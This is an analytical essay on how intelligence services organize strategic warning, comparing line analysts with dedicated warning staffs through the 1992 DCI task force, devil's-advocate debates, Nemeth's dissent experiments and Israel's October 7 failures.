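The slogan that every analyst is a warning analyst can mean that every analyst has a duty to warn, that every analyst is able to warn, or that an intelligence service needs no separate warning office. People often shift between these claims without noticing.

Almost nobody disputes that an analyst who sees strong evidence of a coming attack should report it, whether or not the agency has a warning staff. But we can't infer much from this duty about how well analysts warn. Davis wrote of the official doctrine that every analyst is a warning officer, "Probably so, if intent rather than effect ..."

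Whether every analyst can do warning work is harder to settle. Proctor argued that nobody had shown how the talents of a good warning analyst differ from those of any good analyst. He thought the real difference was a warning mindset, which training and support from the organization might develop. But he doubted that most analysts could switch between forming judgments and challenging them as needed, because he thought people find it harder to challenge a judgment they have formed themselves. He concluded that every analyst could function as a warning analyst, but later on the same page he called the idea poorly supported.

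Even if every analyst has a duty to warn, a separate warning office may still be necessary. Everyone who works in a hospital has a duty to prevent infections, and surgeons must wash their hands whether or not the hospital has an infection control team. Hospitals still employ these teams, which can notice a pattern across several wards, train other staff and keep working on the problem when everyone else is busy.

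An analyst who is able to warn may still have no time to look for unlikely threats, or may have a supervisor who will not publish the results. Proctor thought these problems were serious because regular offices face constant demand for current intelligence, may reward analysts for the number of papers they publish, and need established assessments. He concluded that all analysts share responsibility for warning, but that there is a very strong case against relying on the regular offices alone.

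The expertise of line analysts is a good reason to give them most of the warning work, but it does not show that they should do all of it. Anyone who wants to close a warning staff therefore also has to show that the regular offices will do the work, that a separate staff adds too little to justify its cost, or that it makes other analysts worse at warning.

Several people who accepted warning as a shared duty also wanted specialists. Turner's 1979 directive had provided for both. Davis wanted regular offices to do most of the warning work, but he saw an important role for the National Intelligence Officer for Warning and other specialized groups. They could issue independent warnings when line analysts were reluctant to contradict their colleagues. They could also give line analysts a temporary place to work, away from the pressures of the home office.

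## Arrangements that combine the two

Many people who have studied warning think an intelligence service needs both models. Line analysts would do most of the warning work, and a few others would look for what the analysts had missed, or at least make sure that somebody was looking. These designs differ in who looks for threats, who can tell a busy office to work on one, who signs the warning and who receives it. The details matter because even a warning officer with an impressive title can be unable to get anyone to follow up a strange report.

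### Six ways to organize warning

Gentry and Gordon sorted governments' warning systems into six types, which Proctor lists in his study. Their "hybrid" type is the mixed arrangement.

| Type | Who looks for threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders as their own analysts | The national leader | The Soviet Union under Stalin, before the German invasion of 1941 |
| Every-analyst model | Line analysts | The United States after 2011 |
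| Separate organization | A warning staff | The National Indications Center, about 1954–1975 |
| Hybrid | Line analysts and a warning officer or staff | The United States under Turner's 1979 directive |
| Whole-of-government system | Many departments, with outside help | Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning program |
| No warning organization | Nobody in particular | Canada in 2021 |

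The last two examples come from John Gilmour's *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture* (2021). Singapore's agencies each add information from their own sources to a shared computer network, and a secretariat narrows the results to a few issues for decision-makers. Canada fits its row only loosely, because it has working intelligence agencies. But Gilmour, who had worked in Canada's national security community, judged the country's capacity for strategic warning negligible and arguably nonexistent.

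### The 1992 task force

The most thorough official case for a mixed arrangement dates from just after the Cold War. In 1992 Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), asked a five-person task force whether the American warning system made sense and was adequate for a changing world. He thought it probably needed fundamental changes. Its first priority had been to warn of an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies, the big-W problem, but he now expected most threats to come from instability around the world.

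For *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), the DCI Task Force heard 47 expert witnesses, whose experience of producing or using warnings went back more than four decades. The report starts from four observations. The first two are that persuasive warning, early enough for leaders to influence events, is the most important service the intelligence agencies can perform, and that the agencies had never managed to provide it reliably because every bureaucratic solution had failed in the long run.

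According to the third observation, all the major warning failures of the previous fifty years happened because the agencies could not put scattered information together, not because they simply lacked information. This may be too sweeping, since analysts misjudged Soviet plans for Cuba in 1962 partly because they lacked information about Khrushchev. But if it is even mostly true, a government can improve its warnings more by changing who reads the evidence than by adding spies and satellites.

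The fourth observation is that the national agencies had never seriously tried to set up dedicated warning analysis for the whole world, except on the danger of a Soviet attack. This changes how we should read the second observation, because none of the earlier reforms that failed had tested a worldwide system.

The task force then found that nobody was responsible for the system as a whole. The directive in force divided duties among many officials below the Director without settling who would answer for the result. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning was useful, but the officer's work had become a substitute for an interagency program when it should have been the center of one. The task force called the national warning system "more of an illusion than a reality". The Pentagon had a working network, but it was too narrow to serve the whole government.

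Officials at the White House, in the Pentagon and on the staffs of the congressional intelligence committees repeatedly praised the warning officer's work as insightful and generally ahead of emerging threats, so its quality does not seem to have been the problem.

The task force also found that warning analysts and other analysts reason in much the same way from the same kinds of sources. Warning analysts were more likely to find threats because, unlike most other analysts, they set out to find them.

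The whole plan was therefore based on the premise that warning is more comprehensive when both line units and dedicated warning elements provide it. The premise is plausible, but the task force supported it with testimony and judgment rather than by comparing the warnings of agencies that had a dedicated element with those of agencies that had none.

It made six recommendations:

1. The Director should explicitly endorse the plan and ask all the agencies to cooperate.
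2. One person should be accountable for warning. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning would become a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, and could add a personal assessment whenever the agencies' joint judgment seemed incomplete or misleading.
3. Each major agency should have a warning element, which could be small but needed experienced analysts and direct access to senior managers.
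4. The agencies should simplify the structure. Each would name an officer for warning, experts would meet at least monthly and issue a warning document each time, and the National Warning Staff would move in with the new vice chairman.
5. Warning should cover the full range of national interests, beyond military attacks and unstable governments.
6. The Director should revise the warning directive to match.

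The third recommendation would have changed daily work the most. The new elements would investigate possible threats themselves and tell line units what leaders were worried about. They would also pass dissenting assessments to other agencies and make sure somebody requested the information needed to check them.

However, each element would stay under its own agency's management, and the vice chairman could give it only "general guidance". The task force had complained that nobody was accountable for warning, but its plan would make one person accountable for analysts whom that person did not control. The task force expected the plan to be only a partial solution. It also thought that structural changes alone could improve warning only marginally, and worried that the agencies would not have the money to carry out the rest.

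### What Gates accepted

Gates replied seven weeks later in *Warning* (1992), a memo he sent to the agency heads as Director of Central Intelligence. He endorsed the strategy, including its combination of line units and dedicated elements. He told each major agency to set up or designate a warning element, and he moved the National Warning Staff in with the warning officer. But he was not persuaded he needed another vice chairman. He promised the officer enough authority to do the job and said he could change the officer's status later if that was not enough.

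Gates also gave warning a narrower scope than the task force, which had wanted it to include subjects such as economic competitiveness, energy and the environment. He thought the system would work only if warning meant sounding an alarm about something that might require action, rather than just keeping policymakers informed. He limited it to events that could involve American forces, even if only for an embassy evacuation, or that could suddenly damage foreign policy, such as a coup or a surge of refugees. The national warning function would deal only with possible developments in the next six months.

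The memo set out a procedure for each warning. If the warning element at the Defense Intelligence Agency thinks a coup is likely in a friendly country, for example, it can start a warning report through the warning officer, who can also start one without being asked. The report goes first to the Director and the heads of the agencies, perhaps within an hour or two after it is finished. Each agency must reply in writing by the warning officer's deadline. At the same time, another official reports on what information the agencies are collecting about the country.

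The warning officer summarizes all this for the Director and forwards the replies. The Director, or the deputy in the Director's absence, then decides whether to release the warning to policymakers. The Director can also order a National Intelligence Estimate on the danger, which the warning officer would produce with the regional experts. Either decision starts a new effort to collect information.

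Gates wanted to avoid many false alarms and to stop other officials from dismissing warnings. The compulsory replies served both purposes, since an agency that doubted the warning had to say so in writing. But the procedure caused some delay and made the warning officer less independent. Turner's 1979 directive had let the officer go directly to the president when time was short, whereas Gates's procedure required the Director or the deputy to approve the release.

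The six-month limit made warnings more urgent and easier to check, but it excluded much of what other writers mean by strategic warning. Gilmour thought that looking six to twenty-four months ahead suited analysts and decision-makers best, and Gates's system would not have covered that period. The DCI Task Force had found little organized work on long-term warning in any of the agencies, and the memo did not assign that work to the warning system.

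The warning officer therefore gained the power to start a report and demand answers to it, but not to assign analysts. The memo left the warning elements under their parent agencies' control, as the task force had proposed.

### Closer to policymakers or further from their daily demands

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jack Davis argued that good warnings could fail because leaders had no stake in them. He concluded from the public record that American officials had received strategic warning about al-Qaeda and believed it, but had not taken protective measures to match. Davis (2003) suggested that they might have committed themselves more fully if the warning had reflected their own conclusions.

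He therefore wanted policy officials to take part in every step, from choosing the topics and setting the standards to selecting and monitoring the indicators. His model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers work together on a single government assessment, though he admitted he might be romanticizing it.

Davis (2002) describes an earlier version of this idea from a 1996 working group, which wanted to judge warning by whether the country was ready for an attack, even if the attack came as a surprise. Analysts would first help officials decide how much to prepare, and then help them examine ways to limit the damage. Davis notes that the many reform proposals of the 1990s mostly overlooked this change in the analyst's role.

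He also wanted more analysts to work on strategic warning, because it seemed to have suffered most from the staff cuts of the 1990s. Most of these analysts would stay in the regular offices. A serious project would usually need a team from several disciplines, and the National Intelligence Officer for Warning would advise the team on method and help it reach senior officials.

The main risk of this design is that policymakers will dominate it. Davis cited Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as cases where officials did not always keep intelligence and policy apart. He relied on leaders to tolerate no abuses, which is a weak safeguard when those leaders dislike the warning. While analysts were scarce, he also wanted to choose topics by asking policymakers which developments worried them most. This would hold their attention but favor dangers they already know about. Davis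 insisted that analysts must still point out the others.

The WMD Commission, a presidential panel that studied the mistaken American judgments about Iraq's weapons, was more worried about policymakers' daily demands. In *Analysis* (2005), a chapter of its report, it described an Iraq analyst so busy with current intelligence that he stopped reading his incoming reports. A junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons picked out the ones that might interest him.

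The commission proposed a long-term analysis unit within the National Intelligence Council, kept separate from daily work. Its analysts would study neglected strategic threats and lead projects with experts from other agencies and from outside government. At least half of them would be on loan from the agencies, typically for two years. The commission expected them to arrive knowing what mattered to decision-makers and to return to their agencies with a deeper knowledge of their subjects.

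Rotation would keep the unit in touch with the line offices, but its analysts would have less experience with warning. If Grabo was right that a real warning crisis occurs about twice a decade, many of them would leave without having worked on one. The unit would also mainly produce research, so a leader might receive an excellent study of a danger without realizing that it was meant as a warning.

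The commission preferred to appoint a devil's advocate case by case rather than create an office whose only job was to disagree. It thought such an office would lose credibility over time and develop biases of its own. It also hoped that analysts returning from the new unit would spread the habit of challenging assumptions.

### Who can assign the work

The Pentagon's Defense Warning Network gives its coordinator more authority than Gates gave his. The Department of Defense set out the network's rules in a directive, *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), and amended it in 2020. In August 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, still included the directive in its official list, *DoW Issuances*.

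Analysts throughout the defense agencies and military commands look for threats. The intelligence director of the Joint Staff runs this network day to day. The director decides which command or service is responsible for each warning problem, and keeps a staff that both manages the work and does warning analysis. The regional commands must also act on warning assignments from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

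The network can express a warning as a numbered "watch condition", which according to Proctor ranges from 4, when the environment could produce a crisis, to 1, when a crisis is imminent. A council of senior defense officials is the main forum for reaching consensus on matters such as whether to issue a warning. The Department of Defense also expects the network to bring forward minority opinions that ordinary analysis tends to discount. These aims conflict, because the easiest way to reach consensus is often to soften the minority's view. Gilmour warned that assessments written by consensus can lose their urgency, and wanted them to include dissenting views.

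The drawback of this design is its narrow reach. It exists to warn leaders inside the Defense Department. The department's top policy official can advise the council but has no vote, and the CIA and ODNI take part only when the council asks for their advice. Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, told FedScoop that neither agency was responsible for setting warning procedures or passing on warnings within the department.

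Proctor describes a plan by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy for a small office in the Executive Office of the President, outside the intelligence agencies. It would have a "broad, even intentionally vague, mandate" to look across all departments for emerging threats, and could take its findings directly to decision-makers. But Proctor found it unclear how such an office would follow a threat over months or manage warning during a crisis. A small team would still need the agencies for most of that work.

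Gilmour proposed a similar arrangement for Canada, a unit with staff on loan from several agencies. It would sit in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, where he expected it to have enough influence to obtain information from other agencies. He also wanted to keep the unit separate from day-to-day analysis so that its staff would not gradually become line analysts. This separation creates a timing problem, because the unit would have to decide when to hand a growing threat over to the regular offices.

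Gentry and Gordon preferred a small unit of senior analysts that could bypass coordination, in which other offices review a paper before it goes out. Those offices could then no longer delay or weaken a warning, but they would also lose the chance to catch its mistakes. Jason Manosevitz reviewed their book in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?* and objected that they had not dealt with the danger of groupthink or of analysts choosing only the evidence that suited them. Gates's procedure is a possible compromise because other agencies must comment on a warning but cannot stop it from reaching the Director.

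Proctor would leave most of the search with line offices and make warning specialists "mission managers" who coordinate the work and press analysts to consider unlikely dangers. Some would work in teams with military planners or policymakers, so that each warning was written for a particular person who could act on it. The officers who brief leaders in person could deliver the warnings. This design keeps the line offices' expertise and needs few extra people, but most of the evidence would still come from analysts with other work to do.

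The National Intelligence Council has tried a modest version of this role. In *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) reported that the council was testing whether some of the subjects its officers cover needed a special warning adviser. They doubted that any structure could solve the problem, and thought that data and analytic methods probably mattered more.

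Appointing an adviser or coordinator who cannot assign work may combine the weaknesses of both pure models. Suppose a coordinator notices that nobody has followed up a report of unusual troop movements. The coordinator can ask the responsible office to investigate, but if the office is busy the report will go unexamined, as it might under the every-analyst model. Other analysts may also assume that the coordinator is handling the report, which is the usual worry about a separate staff.

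Proctor would let the specialists assign work to line analysts "on occasion". He had criticized hybrid organizations for often needing an unrealistic amount of this authority and unrealistic access to leaders. His version needs less of this authority, but the head of a line office would still have to accept that an outsider can sometimes take an analyst away from the daily report.

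## Whether ordinary analysts and their offices can warn

Proctor's specialists are needed to press line analysts only if those analysts and their offices can't warn without help. He concluded that individual analysts may be able to warn but that their offices probably won't let them do enough of it. If he is right, training analysts won't solve the problem as long as their supervisors want something else from them.

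### How Proctor studied the question

Proctor used grounded theory, a method in which a researcher builds a theory from documents and interviews rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. He read articles, manuals and book chapters about warning and gave each of the most important ideas a short label, or code, such as "cry wolf". This produced 227 coded entries. Between March and May 2023 he held 11 consultations with analysts and senior leaders from military commands and ODNI. He also coded the notes of a workshop on 11 May 2023, where about 25 people from intelligence and law enforcement agencies discussed warning in small groups.

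The consultations and the workshop added 231 entries. The final list had 265 different codes, which he sorted into four themes: guarding against surprise, communicating for effect, the range of threats, and the conditions in which analysts work. By then new material was barely changing the scheme, so he decided he had enough.

This method can show how people in the field think about warning but not who warns best, because Proctor didn't compare anyone's warnings with what happened later. He also judged codes by their meaning rather than their frequency, so the totals don't show how many experts held a view. He accepted that another researcher with the same material would probably arrive at a different theory.

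His own career may have influenced the result. Over six years he had taught the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning course, served as the senior intelligence analyst for the Defense Warning Network, and managed the network's policy and training. He wrote that nobody should assume he was completely impartial. Many of the people he consulted also worked in defense warning, and he assumed from the start that something distinguishes warning from other analysis. Even so, he rejected the claim, cherished by many warning specialists, that only a few people have the right character for the job.

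### Able analysts in unsuitable offices

Grabo listed traits of good warning analysts, and Gentry and Gordon endorsed the list. Proctor replied that nobody had shown how good warning analysts differ in talent from other good analysts. This leaves the claim of a difference unproven but does not show that it is false.

Researchers could test Grabo's claim by giving analysts old reports from before several real crises and several false alarms, with the countries disguised, and recording who warns at the right times. If the same people consistently did well, and were not simply the best ordinary forecasters, the claim would have good support. Proctor cites no such test for or against it.

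He then asked whether warning differs from ordinary analysis and decided that it mostly doesn't, since good analysts already see protecting leaders from surprise as their job. The remaining difference was the warning mindset. The 1992 task force had made a similar point, finding that warning analysts spot threats because they set out to find them.

Proctor doubted that most analysts could switch into this mindset when needed. He relied on Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of intelligence analysis and observed that mindsets form quickly and resist change. Analysts need some picture of a foreign government to make sense of the reports about it. But an analyst who has decided, after years of study, that a general is loyal to the president will read a report that the general has sent his family abroad as news of a holiday rather than a warning sign.

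Proctor thought training might help, and cited the psychologist Carol Dweck's research on growth mindsets as evidence that people can change how they think. This is weak support, because Dweck studied people's beliefs about whether they can improve their own abilities, which is very different from setting aside a judgment about a foreign army on request. Proctor did not study how well such training works.

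Even if the training works, analysts do not choose most of what they write, because their branches and divisions set the priorities. Proctor therefore asked whether every branch could be a warning branch. Because of the pressures on regular offices, he thought the evidence against this was much stronger than the evidence against individual analysts' ability to warn.

Suppose an analyst wants two weeks to investigate whether a stable ally might collapse, but could use the time to write four short papers that readers have asked for. A supervisor who chooses the four papers does what the agency rewards, and may also share the analyst's belief that the ally is safe. Other supervisors face similar choices, so a duty to warn could lapse in many offices at once without anyone deciding to drop it.

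This part of the argument is plausible and fits cases such as the Iraq analyst who was too busy with current intelligence to read his incoming reports. But it rests on judgment, because Proctor did not count warnings that offices declined to publish or compare agencies that reward their analysts differently. He also agreed with Gentry and Gordon that dedicated warning teams have incentive problems of their own.

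### Ordering analysts to question themselves

The United States has tried to make regular offices question their own judgments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to conduct alternative analysis. A 2007 directive required analysts to routinely use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for checking a judgment, such as listing the assumptions behind it or comparing the evidence for several rival explanations.

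Marchio, who evaluated intelligence papers at ODNI for 11 years, found that the agencies responded with more training but used the techniques inconsistently. In 2009 Heuer told the National Academy of Sciences that using them was the exception even at the National Intelligence Council. In 2016 the research organization RAND reported that use had greatly increased, but that most agencies did not systematically track it. The 2015 revision of the directive, which Marchio led, dropped the passage about the techniques, partly because of a worry that analysts were using them just to get a better score from evaluators.

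The record has gaps because analysts sometimes used a technique without mentioning it in the finished paper, and nobody has confirmed scientifically that the techniques improve analysis. But this kind of self-criticism did not become routine despite a law, a directive and years of training. We would expect that failure from Proctor's argument about offices.

### The American debate over a devil's advocate

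If analysts find it hard to attack their own assessments, an agency could appoint somebody else to do it. American officials argued about this for more than a year after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Colby had become Director of Central Intelligence a month before the war began. On 27 October he told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the agencies had not clearly warned of the war and needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus. In December Colby's staff wrote in a memo that everyone wanted a challenge mechanism but would quarrel over the details.

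In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, told Colby that one of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. Graham proposed that the officer in charge of an Estimate appoint someone to look for weaknesses in earlier papers on the subject. He thought this might be most useful for Estimates that passed unanimously year after year. He suggested that the advocate's view could go in an annex, clearly labeled as artificial.

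The staff's Product Review Division spent most of 1974 studying the idea. According to Marchio, the division mainly interviewed current and former managers of analysis and National Intelligence Officers, and most opposed the idea. They thought analysts and supervisors should challenge each other while a paper was being drafted. Some predicted that a person told to disagree would take more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone would know that person was playing a role. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that nobody had any reason to think correct. A few would have made an exception for judgments that could be disastrous if wrong.

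Many of these people ran the offices that a devil's advocate would have criticized, so their opposition is not surprising. The study noted that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect. It also noted that the board of senior officers that had once questioned every part of a draft Estimate no longer existed, and that analysts from current intelligence offices now wrote most of the papers. The managers' preferred solution would not fill that gap.

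Richard Shryock, who ran the division, thought his colleagues had misunderstood the purpose of a challenger. He wanted one to help analysts think, not to give policymakers a second opinion. After leading several reviews of intelligence failures, he had identified three hazards of the profession: preconceptions, a consensus that keeps reinforcing itself, and too much attention to current intelligence. He thought the best challenger would be an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read "every scrap" of the daily reporting, and that knowing less about the country might even help.

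George Carver, who headed the National Intelligence Officers, replied with a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are, and that the proposal showed a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. He agreed that papers with near-unanimous support needed particular care when vital interests were at stake, and proposed that the officer in charge of each paper make sure people could argue freely. This does not really answer Shryock, because people who share an assumption can argue freely without questioning it.

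In February 1975 Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who now held Graham's post, sent Colby a compromise. The National Intelligence Officers would make sure that papers included minority views, and would report the main disputes to the Director or the agencies' joint board. Carver could also appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for a paper that was unusually significant, contained clearly controversial judgments, or could do serious harm if it was wrong. The advocate would work on the paper throughout and seek out other dissenters. But Carver, who would decide when to appoint an advocate, was one of the idea's sharpest critics.

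Marchio found no record that Colby ever made a decision. In 1982 a review panel was still recommending that the agencies try a devil's advocate on one or two subjects. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA quickly set up a Red Cell to think unconventionally, and the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post. In 1974, officials had argued about whether people would take an artificial dissenter seriously, but they had no experiments to help them decide.

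### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, later ran such experiments and described two of them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, begun in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose among eight ranges, from $1–$75,000 to more than $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people would favor a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

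The messages participants received from the rest of the group were preprogrammed. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. Nemeth varied the third, who agreed as well, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments.

Afterward the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have made them more sure of a first opinion it was meant to make them doubt.

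Nemeth's second experiment addressed the objection that participants had not known what the devil's advocate really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenter typed in dissenting comments from a script. Nemeth compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe what she was arguing. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

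The three kinds of devil's advocate made no significant difference to the number or quality of solutions. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. One devil's advocate held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, and everyone knew she meant them, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggested in Spirituality & Health that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

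Her account does not give the size of these effects, and more ideas do not necessarily lead to a better decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues measured decisions directly by having 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favorite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with real disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

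These results suggest that a sincere warning can do some good even if the threat never arrives, because it makes others look at the evidence again. But the experiments were short, and the participants had no careers or published forecasts to defend. Nemeth also kept the arguments identical, so she could not measure the value of a dissenter bringing new evidence, which is a large part of what a warning staff is supposed to do.

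The findings matter most for how an agency defines a challenger's job. If an office must argue against every major assessment, its readers can't tell when it believes its own argument. They have more reason to pay attention to dissent from a warning staff that is free to agree with the majority. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, adds that an appointed advocate has little to gain by pressing hard. It recommends using people who already disagree or who know different things, which is closer to Shryock's outsider than to Graham's annex.

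### Israel's review department

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence was committed to a view of Arab intentions that ruled out an all-out attack. Since the years after the war, it has had a permanent review department that acts as devil's advocate. The department is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* traces it to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war. William Kaplan wrote in the Toronto Star that the department could obtain any intelligence it needed and criticize existing views, and that officials had to consider its reports.

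The commission had wanted much more than this. Roll (2025) recounts in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that the commission blamed the failure largely on the dominance of military intelligence. It recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry, and an analysis unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Most of its recommendations had no lasting effect, so military intelligence still dominated Israel's national assessments. The review department was part of military intelligence and had only a handful of staff by 2023.

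In September 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the review department challenged this in notes on 21 and 26 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority showing signs of recovery. He made the same case at an annual strategic assessment session on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

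These details come from a letter the unit's head wrote that December, which Channel 12 reported and The Times of Israel relayed in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an obvious reason to present his warnings in the best light. According to the letter, both notes were widely distributed to military and political decision-makers. The Cipher Brief also reports two assessments that September, and that senior officials ignored both.

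The first note came 16 days before Hamas attacked on 7 October, which was enough time to reinforce the border or look harder for signs of an attack. But the warning, as reported, predicted only that a confrontation would come soon, without describing a mass raid into Israel or giving a date. To judge the department's skill, we would also need to know about its earlier dissents, since a unit that regularly argues against the prevailing view will sometimes be right by chance.

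Senior officers kept to the prevailing assessment until the last hours before the attack. The night before, the head of Southern Command reviewed the suspicious and reassuring signs from Gaza with other commanders. According to Israel Hayom (2026), he told them everyone agreed that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was almost zero. A later military intelligence investigation found that analysts had explained the unusual activity as an exercise, or as Hamas preparing for an Israeli attack.

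Israel even had an indicator list for this kind of raid. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that its key element was the behavior of the Nukhba, Hamas's raiding force. The sudden activation of SIM cards in Gaza that night was not the sign the list relied on most. The list depended on an assumption about what the attackers would do first. Israel Hayom reports that Israel had monitored the Nukhba closely, whereas Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200, the army's main electronic intelligence unit, had deliberately not kept lower-ranking Hamas operatives under active surveillance.

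The army published some of its own findings in early 2025. According to Roll's summary, the main finding about military intelligence was that its officers misread the signs of an attack because they believed Hamas was deterred. Israel's political leaders shared that belief and had based much of their Palestinian policy on it. The head of the review department was therefore contradicting his government as well as his superiors.

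It is still unclear what happened to his notes after he sent them. CTC Sentinel (2024) expected many of the facts about the attack to stay classified for decades. Yehoshua reported in *October 7 was not an accident* that the commander of Unit 8200 complained that the army's investigation had overlooked the root causes. In June 2025 the government was still reluctant to appoint an official state commission. Ben-Zur (2026) wrote in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7* that the prime minister's oversight of intelligence needed further examination. Officials may have read the notes and found them unconvincing, or dismissed them because disagreeing was the department's job. Nemeth's results make the second explanation plausible but can't show that it is true.

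### The sergeant's warning

Sincere dissenters did no better. In late September or early October 2023, a sergeant in Unit 8200, identified only as V, emailed senior intelligence officers that the Hamas plan was no longer only on paper and that "the sword is coming", according to IDA, an American defense research institute. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

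Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, describes a young woman, perhaps the same sergeant, who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilian and military targets. Separately, women who watched the border for the army reported that Hamas was practicing ways to knock out security cameras.

Unit 8200 had also obtained a Hamas invasion plan more than a year before the attack. The plan, known as "Jericho Wall", became an intelligence report in 2022. According to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, nobody briefed the head of the army's operations division on it while he held that post.

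These cases support the claim that ordinary analysts can warn. The reported warnings from junior staff were much more specific than those from the official devil's advocate, and came from people following Hamas's training or watching the fence. But the cases also support Proctor's doubts about offices, because the warnings had to pass through superiors who believed Hamas was deterred. Unlike Nemeth's participants, who met as equals, V was a sergeant trying to persuade senior officers.

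The sergeant had detailed evidence but little influence, while the head of the review department could reach the country's leaders but apparently had only a general argument. The department was entitled to see any intelligence it wanted, but its notes, as reported, rely on diplomacy and Palestinian politics and do not mention Hamas's exercises. Under Wilson's 1975 plan, the devil's advocate would have had to look for other dissenters in the agencies. That might have been more useful in Israel than another general argument.

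The Cipher Brief argues instead that intelligence agencies should train all their analysts in structured techniques rather than rely on a few official contrarians. Such training might have helped the lieutenant colonel, but V had already reached the right conclusion. American experience also suggests that training analysts this way does not easily change what their offices do.

Giving the same subject to more than one agency does not always prevent a failure to warn, either. In 1973 military intelligence alone assessed Egypt and Syria, but by 2023 it shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Roll reports that Shin Bet's review found that it, too, had largely failed to recognize the signs. Both agencies had made the same mistake about what Hamas wanted.

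## Whether a separate staff makes other analysts warn less

Israel gained little from having two agencies watch Gaza, because both misread Hamas. Critics of warning staffs fear that adding one could even leave a country with less warning, because they expect line analysts to relax once somebody else has the job. Whether the critics are right depends on how much the staff catches and how far the line analysts relax.

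### The break-even point

Suppose line offices catch a share L of real threats, and the warning staff catches a share S of those the line offices miss. The line offices miss 1 − L of the threats, so the two together catch L + (1 − L)S.

In an example with invented numbers, line analysts catch 60 of every 100 real threats on their own. A new warning staff catches a quarter of the other 40, which raises the total to 70. Then the line analysts start leaving warning to the staff and catch only 40. The staff catches a quarter of the 60 they now miss, so the total falls to 55, which is worse than the 60 caught without a staff.

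To find the point at which the staff starts to do harm, call the line offices' new catch rate L′ and set the new total equal to the old L:

L′ + (1 − L′)S = L, so L′ = (L − S)/(1 − S)

With L at 60 percent and S at 25 percent, L′ is about 47 percent. The line offices could therefore lose about 13 of their 60 catches before the staff did more harm than good. A less useful staff leaves less room:

| Share of missed threats the staff catches (S) | Total caught if line offices stay at 60% | Line offices' break-even catch rate |
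|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 58% |
| 15% | 66% | 53% |
| 25% | 70% | 47% |
| 40% | 76% | 33% |

The formula probably understates the staff's contribution a little, because it assumes that S stays the same when line analysts relax. The additional threats those analysts would miss are ones they used to catch, so these threats should be easier to spot than average, and the staff might catch more than its usual share of them.

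The same numbers can be used to assess the charge of duplication. Suppose the staff also spots 50 of the 60 threats that the line offices catch. Five out of six of its correct warnings then repeat what somebody else has already reported, but it still adds ten threats that nobody else caught. To match that by joining the line offices, the same six analysts would have to raise those offices' catch rate from 60 to 70 percent, which would be hard in a large service. If S is only 5 percent, they would have to raise it by just two points, and the critics have a better case.

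### Shared sources and shared assumptions

Engineers often add a backup because two independent checks are much better than one. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty parts. A second, equally good and completely independent inspector would find 70 percent of the rest, for a total of 91 percent. But Cymek adds that people who do the same task are rarely independent.

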